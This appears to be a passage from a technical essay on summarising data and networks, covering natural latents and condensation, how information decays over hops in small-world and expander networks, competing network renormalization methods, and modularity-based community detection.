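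The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Single coin flips have no natural latent, yet any two large batches of flips from the same coin reveal its bias. A more general test is to check whether the latent from one partition satisfies mediation and redundancy over the blocks of the other. If it satisfies both, the two partitions agree. If it satisfies only redundancy, the agreement is one-way. For example, the pay bits are redundant over the mixed halves but don't mediate between them, because the halves also share the rain. The natural latent over the mixed halves therefore determines the pay bits, but the pay bits don't determine it.

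Nearly identical partitions can still give noticeably different errors. If we move one Lyon resident into the Nantes block, that person's answer about the rain gives information about the other 49 Lyon records, and the mediation error of the pay bits rises from zero to about 0.28 bits. With three misplaced residents, it is about 0.59 bits. Adding Lyon's rain to the latent would remove this error, but three answers aren't enough to determine the rain, so the redundancy error would rise to about 0.41 bits. Blocks derived from a noisy estimate of distance are likely to contain a few such mistakes.

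### Keeping every latent, with a list of what it affects

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation avoids the choice between cities and professions by allowing many latents at once. *Condensation* explains the theory with the example of an information desk that keeps its information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook that has a relevant tag, and a good system keeps the total text fetched small. For the survey, one notebook would hold Lyon's rain and be tagged with the 50 people in Lyon, another would hold the nurses' pay and be tagged with the 50 nurses, and so on. The notebooks together would hold all four bits, and the tags would show which bits any given partition keeps.

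*Research directions in condensation* describes a very similar case, in which the latents are the biases of several dice and each observation is the sum of rolls of, say, two of them. If there are enough observations of each die, and no two dice affect nearly the same set of observations, two people who both organise the data well should find matching latents. The survey looks favourable by this standard because, although 25 people are both nurses and in Lyon, another 25 people in Lyon are not nurses and another 25 nurses are not in Lyon.

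Condensation still needs a list of variables to start from. *Condensation* warns that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and suggests treating the variables as the questions we want to answer. *Condensation and relevance* adds that condensation and natural latents both assume that the agents already share a few such variables. Choosing how to group observations into variables can also remain a problem. In a version of the theory that uses particular strings instead of probabilities, a single coin flip takes one binary digit to write down however biased the coin is. Knowing the bias shortens the description only if we group several flips into one variable.

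Some cases fall between the survey, where the two summaries are unrelated, and the gas, where they are the same. *Research directions in condensation* gives the example of a random walk, which moves up or down by one at each step. Two people repeatedly divide its timeline into shorter intervals and record the position at each cut. If one first cuts a walk of 1,000 steps at step 500 and the other at step 480, their first records are different variables. But the position at step 500 is typically about 22 steps from the start, and knowing the position at step 480 reduces the uncertainty to about 4.5 steps. A few of one person's records predict each of the other's fairly well, although the records don't match one to one. It is an open question how far this pattern extends, for instance whether it holds for two renormalization schemes applied to the same magnet near its critical point.

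## Does information fade with the number of hops in a network?

The obvious way to measure distance in a friendship network is to count hops. If dependence faded with each hop in every network, as it does in the line of bits, we could treat nodes many hops apart as far apart and keep only the information that travels that far.

In many networks, information doesn't fade with the number of hops. Some have no nodes that are many hops apart. In some, the boundary around a region is nearly as large as the region itself, so it filters out very little. Information can also reach a distant part of a network along so many paths that the errors average out.

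### Almost everything is equally far away

Suppose a network has a million nodes, each linked to ten others chosen at random. Each of a node's 10 neighbours leads to 9 new nodes, so about 90 nodes are two hops away, 810 are three hops away and 65,610 are five hops away. The sixth hop would add 590,490 if no two paths led to the same node, but that is over half the network, so paths must start to overlap. Allowing for the overlaps, about 41% of all pairs are six hops apart, 51% are seven hops apart, and the farthest pairs are about eight hops apart.

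Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, give the mean distance in such a network as roughly $\ln N / \ln(2k-1)$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $2k$ is the average number of links per node. For a million nodes with an average of ten links each, that is 6.3 hops, and making the network a thousand times larger would add only about three more. On a square grid of a million nodes, the mean is about 667 hops.

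This leaves no long-distance limit in which details could disappear. If the correlation is 0.9 per hop, it is still 0.48 after a single path of seven hops. Hop distance also does little to separate near from far. A rule that keeps whatever matters more than five hops away would keep whatever matters to 93% of the network.

This also happens in networks that are only partly random. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz started with a ring in which each node links only to its nearest neighbours, then moved one end of each link to a random node with probability $p$. The moved links act as shortcuts. On a ring of a million nodes with ten links each, the mean distance without shortcuts is 50,000 hops. Barrat and Weigt found that a fixed number of shortcuts can halve the mean distance on a ring of any size, although the distance still grows in proportion to the ring. If a fixed fraction of the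 links are shortcuts, however small the fraction, the mean distance in a large enough network grows only logarithmically with its size. Networks with this property are called *small-world networks*.

Meanwhile the neighbourhoods hardly change. If a fraction $p$ of the links are shortcuts, the chance that two neighbours of a node are also linked to each other is multiplied by about $(1-p)^3$, a drop of only 3% when one link in a hundred is a shortcut. Ignoring the shortcuts and measuring distance along the ring would require knowing which links are shortcuts. Gabrielli and colleagues point out that in real networks we usually don't know which links are the long-range ones, or whether the distinction makes sense at all.

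Large social networks have similarly short distances. Facebook's *three and a half degrees of separation* (2016) estimates a mean distance of 4.57 hops among 1.59 billion users. Five years earlier, Facebook had fewer than half as many users and the mean distance was slightly longer. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues found in *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011) that 92% of pairs were within five hops of each other and 99.6% within six.

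Distances also depend heavily on which relationships count as links. *The anatomy of a population-scale social network* (Bokányi, Heemskerk and Takes, 2022) used official registers to link all 17.2 million residents of the Netherlands. With only parent-child links, two connected people are on average 75 hops apart. Adding other relatives and household members reduces the average to 9.7, adding next-door neighbours to 6.1, and adding schools and workplaces to 4.6. The distances are short because each person belongs to several groups at once. Only about one in 100,000 links is a long shortcut, joining people who would otherwise be at least six hops apart.

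### Boundaries as large as the regions they surround

On a grid, a square region with 100 nodes on each side contains 10,000 nodes but has only 400 links to the outside. Doubling the side quadruples the number of nodes but only doubles the number of links out, so the larger a region is, the smaller its boundary is relative to the number of nodes inside.

The *expansion constant* measures how far a network departs from this. For every set $S$ containing at most half the nodes, we divide the number of links leaving $S$ by the number of nodes in $S$, and then take the smallest result:

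$$h = \min_{0<|S|\le N/2} \frac{\text{number of links leaving } S}{|S|}.$$

An *expander* is a sparse network in which $h$ is well above zero. Strictly, the term describes a family of ever larger networks in which the number of links per node stays bounded and $h$ never falls below a fixed positive number. Cutting a 1,000 × 1,000 grid down the middle breaks 1,000 links and leaves half a million nodes on each side, so its expansion constant is at most 0.002. For the random network with ten links per node, the constant is almost certainly at least about 2, so any half of that network has at least about a million links to the other half.

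If each node is a variable that depends directly only on its neighbours, a Markov blanket around a region must include every outside node with a link into it. Each outside node has at most ten of the million links, so a blanket around half the random network contains at least 100,000 nodes. A blanket around half the grid needs only one column of 1,000 nodes.

The Telephone Theorem still holds on an expander, but it describes what happens after many nested blankets, and an expander doesn't have room for many. In the random network, each blanket adds at least a fifth to the number of nodes it surrounds, so starting from one node, we enclose half the network after at most about 72 non-overlapping blankets, however we choose them. If each blanket consists of all the nodes at a given number of hops, there is room for only seven or eight. The grid has room for a thousand blankets, one per column,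 none larger than the last.

A small boundary guarantees that a small summary exists, because the boundary itself is one. A large boundary can also allow a small summary, as Wentworth's simulation on the plane showed, but an expander doesn't guarantee one. We would expect this problem in networks like his random graphs, where different distant neighbourhoods often needed different summaries.

Real social networks fall between grids and expanders. Ugander and colleagues found that Facebook friendships cluster strongly by country, so a country's users have fewer friendships outside their group than a random set of the same number of users would.

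### Many noisy copies can preserve a message

Information can also survive many noisy hops. The standard example is a binary tree, in which every node has two children. The root, the node at the top, holds a random bit. Each child copies its parent's bit and makes an error with probability $e$. The nodes in the last generation are called leaves.

The correlation between parent and child is $t = 1 - 2e$, so a single leaf $n$ generations down has correlation $t^n$ with the root. With $e = 0.10$, this is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, after ten generations. But there are now 1,024 leaves, and we can add up all their values, counting each bit as +1 or −1. Using the mean and variance that Mossel, in *Survey*, derives for this total, the square of its correlation with the root is

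$$\frac{(2t^2)^n}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2t^2)^j}.$$

The sum in the denominator is there because leaves with a recent common ancestor also inherit its errors, so they are not independent witnesses.

| Generations | Leaves | One leaf, $e = 0.10$ | All leaves, $e = 0.10$ | One leaf, $e = 0.20$ | All leaves, $e = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
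| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.012 | 0.66 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |

The correlation between the total and the root levels off at about 0.66 with 10% errors but falls to zero with 20%. Each generation doubles the number of leaves but multiplies each leaf's squared correlation with the root by $t^2$, so the outcome depends on whether $2t^2$ is greater than 1. If it is, the new copies more than make up for the new errors. The value of $2t^2$ is 1.28 for $e = 0.10$ and 0.72 for $e = 0.20$, and it equals 1 at an error rate of about 14.6%.

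No other way of using the leaves can beat this threshold. Mossel describes a proof that the leaves together contain no more information about the root than the sum of what each contains alone. So with 20% errors, the million leaves after twenty generations together contain at most about 0.001 bits about the root.

If every node has $b$ children instead of two, the condition becomes $bt^2 > 1$. The line of bits is the case $b = 1$, where information survives only if copying is perfect. In the random network with ten links per node, each new node leads to nine more, and on a tree with $b = 9$ information survives any error rate below one third. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) explains that the condition extends to irregular trees if we replace $b$ with a suitable average called the branching number. Above the threshold, we can still partly recover the root when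 we observe the leaves with added noise.

The way we summarise the leaves can still lose information. Biologists often reconstruct an ancestor's trait by parsimony, which means choosing the history with the fewest changes. Mossel reports that on the binary tree, parsimony stops working at an error rate of 12.5%, while adding up all the leaves works up to 14.6%. Repeatedly replacing groups of descendants with a single majority bit loses information in a similar way. Kadanoff's method does something close to this to a magnet, so repeated coarse-graining can erase a long-range signal that one calculation using all the details would find.

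### Copying pieces of string

Wentworth gives a similar example with lengths instead of bits. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on. If every cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a single piece typically differs from the first string by 10 mm after 100 rounds. The average of all the pieces differs by only about 1 mm, however many more rounds follow.

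Each generation of string is a blanket. The Telephone Theorem implies that there should be a quantity that changes less and less from one blanket to the next, and here that quantity is the average. The averages of the tenth and eleventh generations typically differ by only about 0.02 mm. The average is a property of the whole generation, and no single piece of string gives it accurately.

Unlike the tree of bits, this example has no threshold. Larger cutting errors make the final estimate worse but never useless, because each error only adds noise to the original length. In the tree of bits, a copying error flips the bit, so the expected signal from each leaf shrinks with every generation.

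Information that survives at any distance also need not be a natural latent. Divide the leaves of the binary tree into two blocks, one descended from each of the root's children. Given the root, the blocks are independent, so mediation holds exactly. But a block can at best reveal the bit of the child it descends from, which differs from the root's bit 10% of the time. Someone who knows one block therefore still needs at least 0.47 more bits to describe the root, however many leaves the block has. In the survey of nurses and teachers, by contrast, adding people to each block made the redundancy error as small as we liked.

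### Long-range order in a small world

Trees have only one path between any two nodes. The Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, shows what happens in networks with loops. Linked spins tend to agree, and this tendency weakens as the temperature rises. On a ring without shortcuts, the correlation between spins fades with distance at every temperature above zero.

Barrat and Weigt simulated the model on Watts and Strogatz's networks with up to 8,000 spins. At every rewiring probability they tried, they found a temperature above zero below which most spins across the network point the same way. Very few shortcuts are needed for this alignment, and reducing them from one link in a hundred to one in ten thousand only halves the temperature.

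This happens because spins on the ring already agree over stretches whose length grows as the temperature falls. Once a typical stretch contains at least one shortcut, it also influences a stretch elsewhere. In a simplified version that Barrat and Weigt solved mathematically, correlation along the ring itself still has a finite range at every temperature above zero, so the order comes from the shortcuts linking the stretches.

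*Ising model in small-world networks* reports the same kind of transition in networks built from two- or three-dimensional grids. Physicists call it "mean-field" because each spin behaves roughly as if it responded to the average of the whole network. Grids can also become ordered without shortcuts, but a ring cannot, so a ring needs shortcuts to keep any long-range information.

Below the transition, the direction of the majority is a good long-range summary, like the colour in the line of bits. We can read it from any large part of the network, however many hops away. Above the transition, there is no shared direction to read. The links, and therefore the hop distances, are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from hop distance alone what information survives.

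The strength of the links also matters. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) reviews a model in which shortcuts become weaker with the distance they span along the ring. If their strength falls as any power of that distance, the long-range order disappears at every temperature above zero. A weak shortcut and a strong local link still each count as one hop.

### Does commute time work better?

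The hop count between two nodes depends only on the shortest path, so it is the same whether they are joined by one fragile path or a thousand parallel ones of the same length. *Commute time* depends on all the paths. It is the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one node to the other and back, following a random link at each step. It is a metric, and extra paths between the two nodes usually shorten it.

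Unfortunately, this distance becomes nearly meaningless in many large networks. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that it approaches

$$C_{uv} \approx \mathrm{vol}(G)\left(\frac{1}{d_u} + \frac{1}{d_v}\right),$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the numbers of links at the two nodes and $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the total of these numbers over all nodes. Nothing in the formula depends on where the nodes are. For someone with 10 friends, a close friend who has 20 friends would be farther away than a stranger who has 5,000. Everyone would have the same nearest neighbour, the most popular person in the network. In simulations, von Luxburg and colleagues often found this effect with only about 1,000 nodes.

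An electrical circuit helps explain the formula. If every link is a 1-ohm wire, the commute time between two nodes is proportional to the resistance between them. Current leaves the first node through $d_u$ parallel wires, which have a combined resistance of $1/d_u$ ohms, and enters the second through $d_v$ wires with a combined resistance of $1/d_v$ ohms. There are so many routes in between that they add almost no resistance. In the random walk, the walker takes so long to find a particular node that its starting point no longer matters by the time it gets close.

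The proof requires the smallest number of links per node to grow slowly with the size of the network, so it doesn't strictly cover the network of a million nodes with ten links each. But a calculation that treats each node's surroundings as a tree gives nearly the same result. The commute time is about 2.00 million steps between linked nodes, 2.22 million between nodes two hops apart, and 2.25 million between almost all other pairs. So commute time distinguishes distant nodes even less well than hop distance does.

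Commute time works better when a network has a severe bottleneck. If a single link joins two such networks, it adds 1 ohm to every path between them, five times the combined resistance of the wires at the two ends. Commute time can also recover spatial distance in sparse networks. Rupchin and Mucha (2026), in *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs*, placed nodes at random on a surface and linked those close together. With few links per node, commute time still depended on the distance between nodes. In very dense networks of this kind it no longer does, even though hop counts still roughly follow distance along the surface.

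The failure comes from running the walk until it reaches one particular node. After a few steps, the walker's position depends on the starting point, so diffusion over a limited time may still give a useful distance.

### When hop counts are still useful

Hop distance works well on grids, road maps and other networks where the number of nodes within reach grows slowly. It can also work on branching networks if copying is noisy enough. For example, on a binary tree where each copy has a 20% chance of error, all the leaves together carry less and less information about the root as the number of hops grows.

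In small-world networks, the first one or two hops can still be informative. According to Ugander and colleagues, a Facebook user with 100 friends had about 27,500 friends of friends in 2011. That was 0.004% of all users, so being within two hops of someone was unusual, although being within five was common. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) analysed 173 million interactions on the social network. In 62% of them, users interacted with an author they followed, and in another 18% the author was two follow links away. This is partly because the platform shows people posts from accounts they follow, but that also means information does travel along those links.

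Longer hop counts are especially sensitive to mistakes in the data. Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*, studied a hidden network of concepts that we can see only through a network of words, which is missing some links and contains some false ones. They proved that when there is little noise, we can reliably tell whether a path of a few hops connects two concepts. With moderately more noise, this becomes impossible for paths about as long as the logarithm of the number of concepts. A few false links can bring distant parts of a network close together, as Watts and Strogatz's shortcuts do. So in a network built by extracting relationships from text, "one hop away" is much more reliable than the difference between five hops and six.

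## Which notion of distance should be used to coarse-grain a network?

Researchers have used several distances to apply Kadanoff's method to networks, including one based on diffusion over a limited time. They disagree about which to use, and different choices can produce different summaries of the same network.

Renormalization has three steps, which Kadanoff applied to the magnet. He divided the system into blocks, averaged out the detail inside each block, and adjusted the model's parameters, such as interaction strength, to suit the smaller system.

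The first step is easy on a lattice. Gabrielli and colleagues note that it is also easy when every node interacts equally with every other, because the blocks then also interact equally with one another. Most real networks fall between these extremes.

In the second step, a common rule links two blocks if at least one member of one is linked to a member of the other. With badly chosen blocks, this rule links almost every pair of blocks, as happened with the scattered spins on the magnet. For example, if we divide the random network of a million nodes into 1,000 random blocks of 1,000 nodes, only about 23 of the 499,500 pairs of blocks have no link.

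A network of eight people and seven friendships helps to compare the methods. Ana and Ben are friends, and each has three other friends who know nobody else.

### Shortest paths

Box covering, which Song, Havlin and Makse introduced in 2005, uses hop distance. We choose a maximum distance and cover the network with as few boxes as possible while keeping all nodes in the same box within that distance of each other. Each box then becomes one node of a smaller network.

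With a maximum of one hop, the eight people need six boxes, because none of the other six know each other. Ana shares a box with one of her three friends, but the rule doesn't determine which. With a maximum of two hops, two boxes are enough, and there are four ways to choose them. One of these puts Ana with Ben's friends and Ben with Ana's. With a maximum of three hops, everyone fits in one box.

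Under box covering, some large networks look similar at different scales, in that the distribution of links per node keeps its shape. However, according to Gabrielli and colleagues, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other does not scale the same way. They attribute this to the small-world property, which makes hop counts a poor source of length scales. In the random network of a million nodes, the farthest pairs are about eight hops apart, so only about seven box sizes can be tried before the whole network fits in one box.

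### Coordinates in a hidden space

Geometric renormalization tries to recover a space that could explain the links. In its simplest version, every node has a position on a hidden circle and a popularity $\kappa$. The probability of a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\chi_{ij}}, \qquad \chi_{ij} = \frac{(R\,\Delta\theta_{ij})^{\beta}}{(\mu\,\kappa_i\kappa_j)^{\max(1,\beta)}}.$$

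Here $R$ is the radius of the circle and $\Delta\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the nodes, so $R\,\Delta\theta_{ij}$ is the distance between them along the circle. The parameter $\mu$ sets the average number of links, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability falls with distance.

For example, let $\beta = 2$ and $\mu\kappa_i\kappa_j = 10$ for two ordinary nodes. At a distance of 10 they have a 50% chance of a link, and at a distance of 100 only about 1%. If both nodes were ten times as popular, their chance at a distance of 100 would be 99%. The model can therefore produce long-range links even though nearby nodes are more likely to be linked.

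If we also treat popularity as a second coordinate, the probability of a link depends only on distance in a hyperbolic plane. Room in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance, which suits networks where each hop multiplies the number of nodes within reach.

To coarse-grain a real network, software first finds the coordinates that best explain its links. It then groups nodes that are next to each other on the circle, for example in pairs, and links two groups if any member of one is linked to a member of the other. Finally, it calculates each group's position and popularity from those of its members, so that the formula for $p_{ij}$ still approximately holds.

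Gabrielli and colleagues report a test on networks of human brain connections, mapped from anatomical data at five resolutions. Geometric renormalization of the most detailed network reproduced the main structural properties of the coarser ones. This is good evidence for hidden coordinates in the brain, but software will also assign coordinates to a network with no underlying space.

### Diffusion for a limited time

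Laplacian renormalization uses the flow of heat along links. The *Laplacian* $L$ is a table with each node's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere. If we put one unit of heat on node $j$, the amount at node $i$ after time $\tau$ is the entry $K_{ij}$ of

$$K(\tau) = e^{-\tau L}.$$

Like commute time, this distance takes every path between the two nodes into account, but it stops at a time $\tau$ that we choose. A larger $\tau$ gives larger neighbourhoods.

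The method joins nodes $i$ and $j$ if $K_{ij}(\tau) \ge \min[K_{ii}(\tau), K_{jj}(\tau)]$, that is, if the heat passing from one to the other is at least as much as the heat that would remain at one of them if it started there. All nodes connected by a chain of such pairs form a block.

In the network of eight people, heat that starts with Ana spreads quickly because she has four links. At $\tau \approx 0.81$, she has 19% of it left and each of her three friends also has 19%. From then on, the rule puts Ana in a block with all her friends, and Ben in a block with his. This avoids the choice between her friends that box covering required.

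On a regular lattice, choosing $\tau$ is equivalent to choosing a length proportional to $\sqrt{\tau}$, and the method reproduces Kadanoff's blocks.

Another version follows the physicist Kenneth Wilson and works with patterns of heat instead of blocks of nodes. Any distribution of heat is a sum of patterns, each of which fades at its own rate $\lambda$, leaving a fraction $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ after time $\tau$. The method discards every pattern with $\lambda \ge 1/\tau$. For the eight people at $\tau = 1$, two patterns remain. In one, everyone has the same amount of heat, and in the other, Ana's side and Ben's side have different amounts, which agrees with the two blocks.

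The two versions don't always agree. From $\tau \approx 2.8$, Wilson's version also discards the difference between the sides, while the rule for joining nodes keeps Ana's and Ben's blocks separate at any finite time. So even after choosing diffusion as the distance, we still have to choose how to use it to summarize the network.

### A model that accepts any blocks

Multiscale renormalization doesn't require a distance at all. It looks for a random-graph model that keeps its form however we group the nodes. If links are independent of each other and two blocks are linked whenever any of their members are, the solution in its simplest form is

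$$p_{ij} = 1 - e^{-\delta x_i x_j},$$

where $x_i$ measures how readily node $i$ forms links, and $\delta$ sets the overall number of links.

To see why it works, take one block with $x$-values 1 and 2, another with values 3 and 4, and $\delta = 0.05$. The blocks have no link only if all four possible links between them are missing. The probability of this is

$$e^{-0.05(1\cdot3+1\cdot4+2\cdot3+2\cdot4)} = e^{-0.05\cdot 3\cdot 7} \approx 0.35.$$

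The formula gives the same result for two single nodes with $x$-values 3 and 7, so we can add up the $x$-values in each block and leave $\delta$ unchanged.

An optional factor makes links between distant nodes less likely. Gabrielli and colleagues describe an application to international trade, where $x$ is gross domestic product and the optional factor uses geographical distance. After fitting $\delta$ at one level of detail, researchers could predict the network's main properties at other levels, from 183 countries down to 50 groups of countries.

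The model works equally well for every partition. This is useful when someone else has already chosen the blocks, as when official statistics combine firms into industries, but it also means the model gives no reason to prefer one partition over another.

### How much do the methods disagree?

Earlier methods for coarse-graining networks include box covering and others based on random walks, similar neighbours, symmetries or information. Gabrielli and colleagues conclude that most, if not all, of these methods would be the same procedure on a regular lattice, where the ideas behind them become equivalent. On networks whose nodes differ greatly, the methods can be inconsistent with each other. They present geometric, Laplacian and multiscale renormalization as attempts to put the subject on firmer foundations, but these three approaches also differ in what they aim to preserve.

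*Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization* (Guadagnuolo, Nurisso and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods by how well they preserve random walks. A walk on the original network can be recorded as the sequence of blocks it enters, ignoring steps within a block. On the small network, a walker is equally likely to move to any neighbouring block, so the original walker should also be equally likely to enter each of them next, wherever in its current block it starts.

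They prove that this holds exactly when each node has equally many links to every block next to its own. That number may differ between nodes and may be zero. Their main score is the share of nodes in a block that meet this condition, averaged over all blocks, so a perfect summary scores 1.

Besides geometric and Laplacian renormalization, Guadagnuolo and colleagues tested a method that trains a neural network to choose the blocks. The training aims to preserve the total of $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ over all heat patterns, relative to the number of nodes, at every time $\tau$. This total describes how fast heat spreads through the whole network but not where it goes. They say the method groups nodes with similar structural roles, whether or not the nodes are close together. Grouping the eight people by role would put Ana and Ben in one block and their six friends in another.

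On a network of European roads, the three methods had the following scores. Compression is the percentage by which the number of nodes falls.

| Method | What counts as near | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Similar position on a hidden circle | About 0.20 at 50% and 75% compression, above 0.8 from 99% |
| Laplacian | Strong exchange of heat within time $\tau$ | 0.83 at 33% compression, 0.73 at 84%, 0.77 above 90% |
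| Neural network | Similar role in the network | 0.5 at first, then falling almost to 0 |

The averages over 16 networks had the same three shapes, although individual networks varied. Geometric renormalization never scored well on a network of characters from *A Song of Ice and Fire*, which has no obvious underlying space. Laplacian renormalization did best on average. On one Facebook network, it produced a perfect summary at $\tau = 1$ by merging large groups around popular people and keeping the people who connected those groups as single nodes.

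These results clearly show that the methods differ, but they are weaker evidence that the Laplacian method is best. A test based on random walks favours a method based on diffusion, since the two are closely related. The neural network was trained for a different goal, so its low score doesn't mean it failed at that goal.

The score also rises with block size. A node with no links outside its block counts as meeting the condition, because it has zero links to every neighbouring block. On a square grid, only the central node of a 3 × 3 block meets the condition, so Kadanoff's own blocks score only 0.11. The same method scores 0.64 with 10 × 10 blocks and 0.87 with 30 × 30 blocks. Larger blocks may also explain some of the rise in the geometric method's score on the road network.

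If there are only two blocks, the score is always 1 because each block has only one neighbour, so even the partition that puts Ana with Ben's friends and Ben with Ana's gets a perfect score. The measure can detect that a summary distorts random walks, but a high score doesn't mean that its blocks are meaningful.

Guadagnuolo and colleagues also tested a variant of Laplacian renormalization that ranks all pairs of nodes by how strongly they exchange heat and merges the highest-ranked pairs first. Its score fell at light compression, where the standard version does well, and rose at heavy compression. Both versions use diffusion, so changing only the grouping rule can change how the score varies with compression.

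### Do the differences disappear at large scales?

Physicists are used to results that depend on the renormalization scheme, the choice of blocks and averaging rule. They can reply that only the intermediate results have to depend on it. The important result is the *fixed point*, a description that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged, and different schemes may lead to the same one.

For example, if we repeatedly keep every second bit in the line of bits with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, that correlation falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on. If we keep every third bit, it falls to 0.73, 0.39 and 0.06. The intermediate correlations differ, but both schemes end with independent bits.

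Catanzaro, Garlaschelli and Patil (2026), in *Renormalization of Interacting Random Graph Models*, extend this kind of calculation to networks in which the presence of one link makes others more or less likely. They stress that such a model has no natural nearest neighbours. To get an exact result, they arrange all possible links in a line, let each affect only the two beside it, and repeatedly remove every second one. In one case covered by their equations, the presence of a link initially multiplies the odds of the next link by 7.4. Over three rounds of removal, this factor falls to 2.4, 1.2 and then 1.01. The fixed point is a random graph with independent links.

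This supports the physicists' reply for a model that is mathematically very similar to the line of bits. If even one possible link interacts with three others, removing links creates new interactions and the equations change form. Catanzaro and colleagues leave how results depend on the scheme for a separate study.

The reply is less helpful for a single finite network. If we repeatedly merge a million nodes in pairs, one node is left after about 20 rounds, whichever pairs we choose. Every scheme that keeps merging nodes therefore ends at a single node, which contains no information about the network. Any useful summary comes from an intermediate step, where the result depends on the scheme.

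Researchers can avoid this end point by studying ever larger networks. *Renormalisation of Inhomogeneous Random Graphs* (Avena, Garlaschelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that many random-graph models approach one of two types of fixed point. If the nodes' tendencies to form links don't vary too much, averaging removes the differences and every pair of blocks becomes equally likely to have a link. If a few nodes dominate even large blocks, these tendencies remain extremely unequal at every scale.

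The theorems assume that links are independent given these tendencies, that all blocks have the same number of nodes, and that the number of steps grows without limit. Links in the original network must also become rarer as the number of steps grows, because otherwise every block would end up linked to every other. Real friendship networks don't meet these conditions, because they are finite and two people with a friend in common are more likely to be friends.

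Large differences between nodes can also make small-scale details matter. Avena and colleagues compare two formulas for the probability of a link, $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ and $1-e^{-\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is now proportional to the product of the two nodes' tendencies to form links. The formulas nearly agree for $\kappa = 0.01$, giving 0.990% and 0.995%, but for $\kappa = 10$ they give 91% and 99.995%. If the tendencies vary so widely that their average is infinite, the first formula leads to the equal fixed point and the second to the unequal one.

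These theorems compare different models under one coarse-graining rule. We would need to compare different rules on the same starting graph to know whether rules based on shortest paths, hidden coordinates and diffusion eventually agree. Avena and colleagues suggest this comparison as future work.

### Choosing a distance for a purpose

For now, the choice has to depend on what the coarse-grained network is for. Diffusion distance is sensible for studying something that spreads along links roughly as heat does. Hidden coordinates are more convincing when there is independent evidence of an underlying space, as in a road network. When the blocks are already fixed, the multiscale model can describe the links between them without a distance.

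All four methods summarise the links, not the values of variables at the nodes. In the survey of nurses and teachers, every friendship is between people in the same city, so neither shortest paths nor diffusion could group a nurse in Lyon with a nurse in Nantes. To find the two professions, we would need a different network, such as one that links people who write about similar work.

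## Does a network have one correct division into communities?

The renormalization methods described so far mostly start from a distance between nodes and use it to choose blocks. *Community detection* instead divides a network directly into blocks of nodes, called communities, using only the pattern of links. In most versions, a community has many links inside it and few to the rest of the network. Replacing each community with a single node gives a coarse-grained network. The division also gives a crude distance, in which nodes in the same community are near each other and nodes in different communities are far apart.

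*Community detection in networks* (2016), a guide for practitioners, calls community detection an ill-defined problem. If every network did have one correct division, we would know which nodes to group without first choosing a distance.

### Modularity

The best-known score for a division is *modularity*, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004:

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

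Here $L$ is the number of links in the network, $l_s$ is the number of links inside community $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of its members' link counts, so a link with both ends inside counts twice. The first term is the fraction of all links that lie inside the community. The second is the fraction we would expect there if we rewired the network at random while keeping each node's number of links the same.

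In the network of eight people, Ana and her three friends have three of the seven friendships among themselves and 7 of the 14 link ends, so they contribute 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18. Ben's side contributes the same, for a total of 0.36, the highest score possible for this network. Grouping Ana with Ben's friends and Ben with Ana's friends gives a score of −0.5, because no friendship is inside a group. The score based on random walks was the same for both partitions.

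### The resolution limit

Modularity can miss communities that seem obvious. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, consider a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all linked to each other, and a single link joins it to the next group. There are 330 links in total, and each group has 10 links inside it and 22 link ends. Treating each group as a community gives

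$$Q = 30\left[\frac{10}{330} - \left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.876.$$

Merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives

$$Q = 15\left[\frac{21}{330} - \left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.888.$$

The merged division gets the higher score, although only one link joins the two halves of each pair.

This happens because the score compares the network with a random rewiring of it, which would put an average of 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73 links between any two groups. Neighbouring groups have one link, more than expected, so merging them raises the score. In a ring of 20 groups, the expected number is 1.1, so merging neighbours lowers the score. Whether merging two neighbouring groups raises the score therefore depends on how many other groups there are, even on the far side of the ring.

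Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, trace the problem to the assumption that a link can lead anywhere in the network. Modularity thus compares the network with one that has no distance in it, so an ordinary link between neighbours looks surprising. Replacing each group's outside links with weak links of the same total weight, spread evenly over all the other groups, removes the problem.

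The larger the network, the larger the communities this limit can affect. In a network with five million links, two groups of 56 people would score higher merged than apart if everyone knew everyone else in their own group, one link joined the two groups, and each group had one link to the rest of the network.

Fortunato and Barthélemy also searched for smaller communities inside those found by maximizing modularity in five real networks. In a gene-regulation network of yeast, 9 communities contained 57 smaller ones, and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, 4 contained 15. Each smaller group had more internal links than expected under random rewiring, so it counted as a community by modularity's standard. But dividing the yeast network into all 57 lowered its modularity from 0.74 to 0.68.

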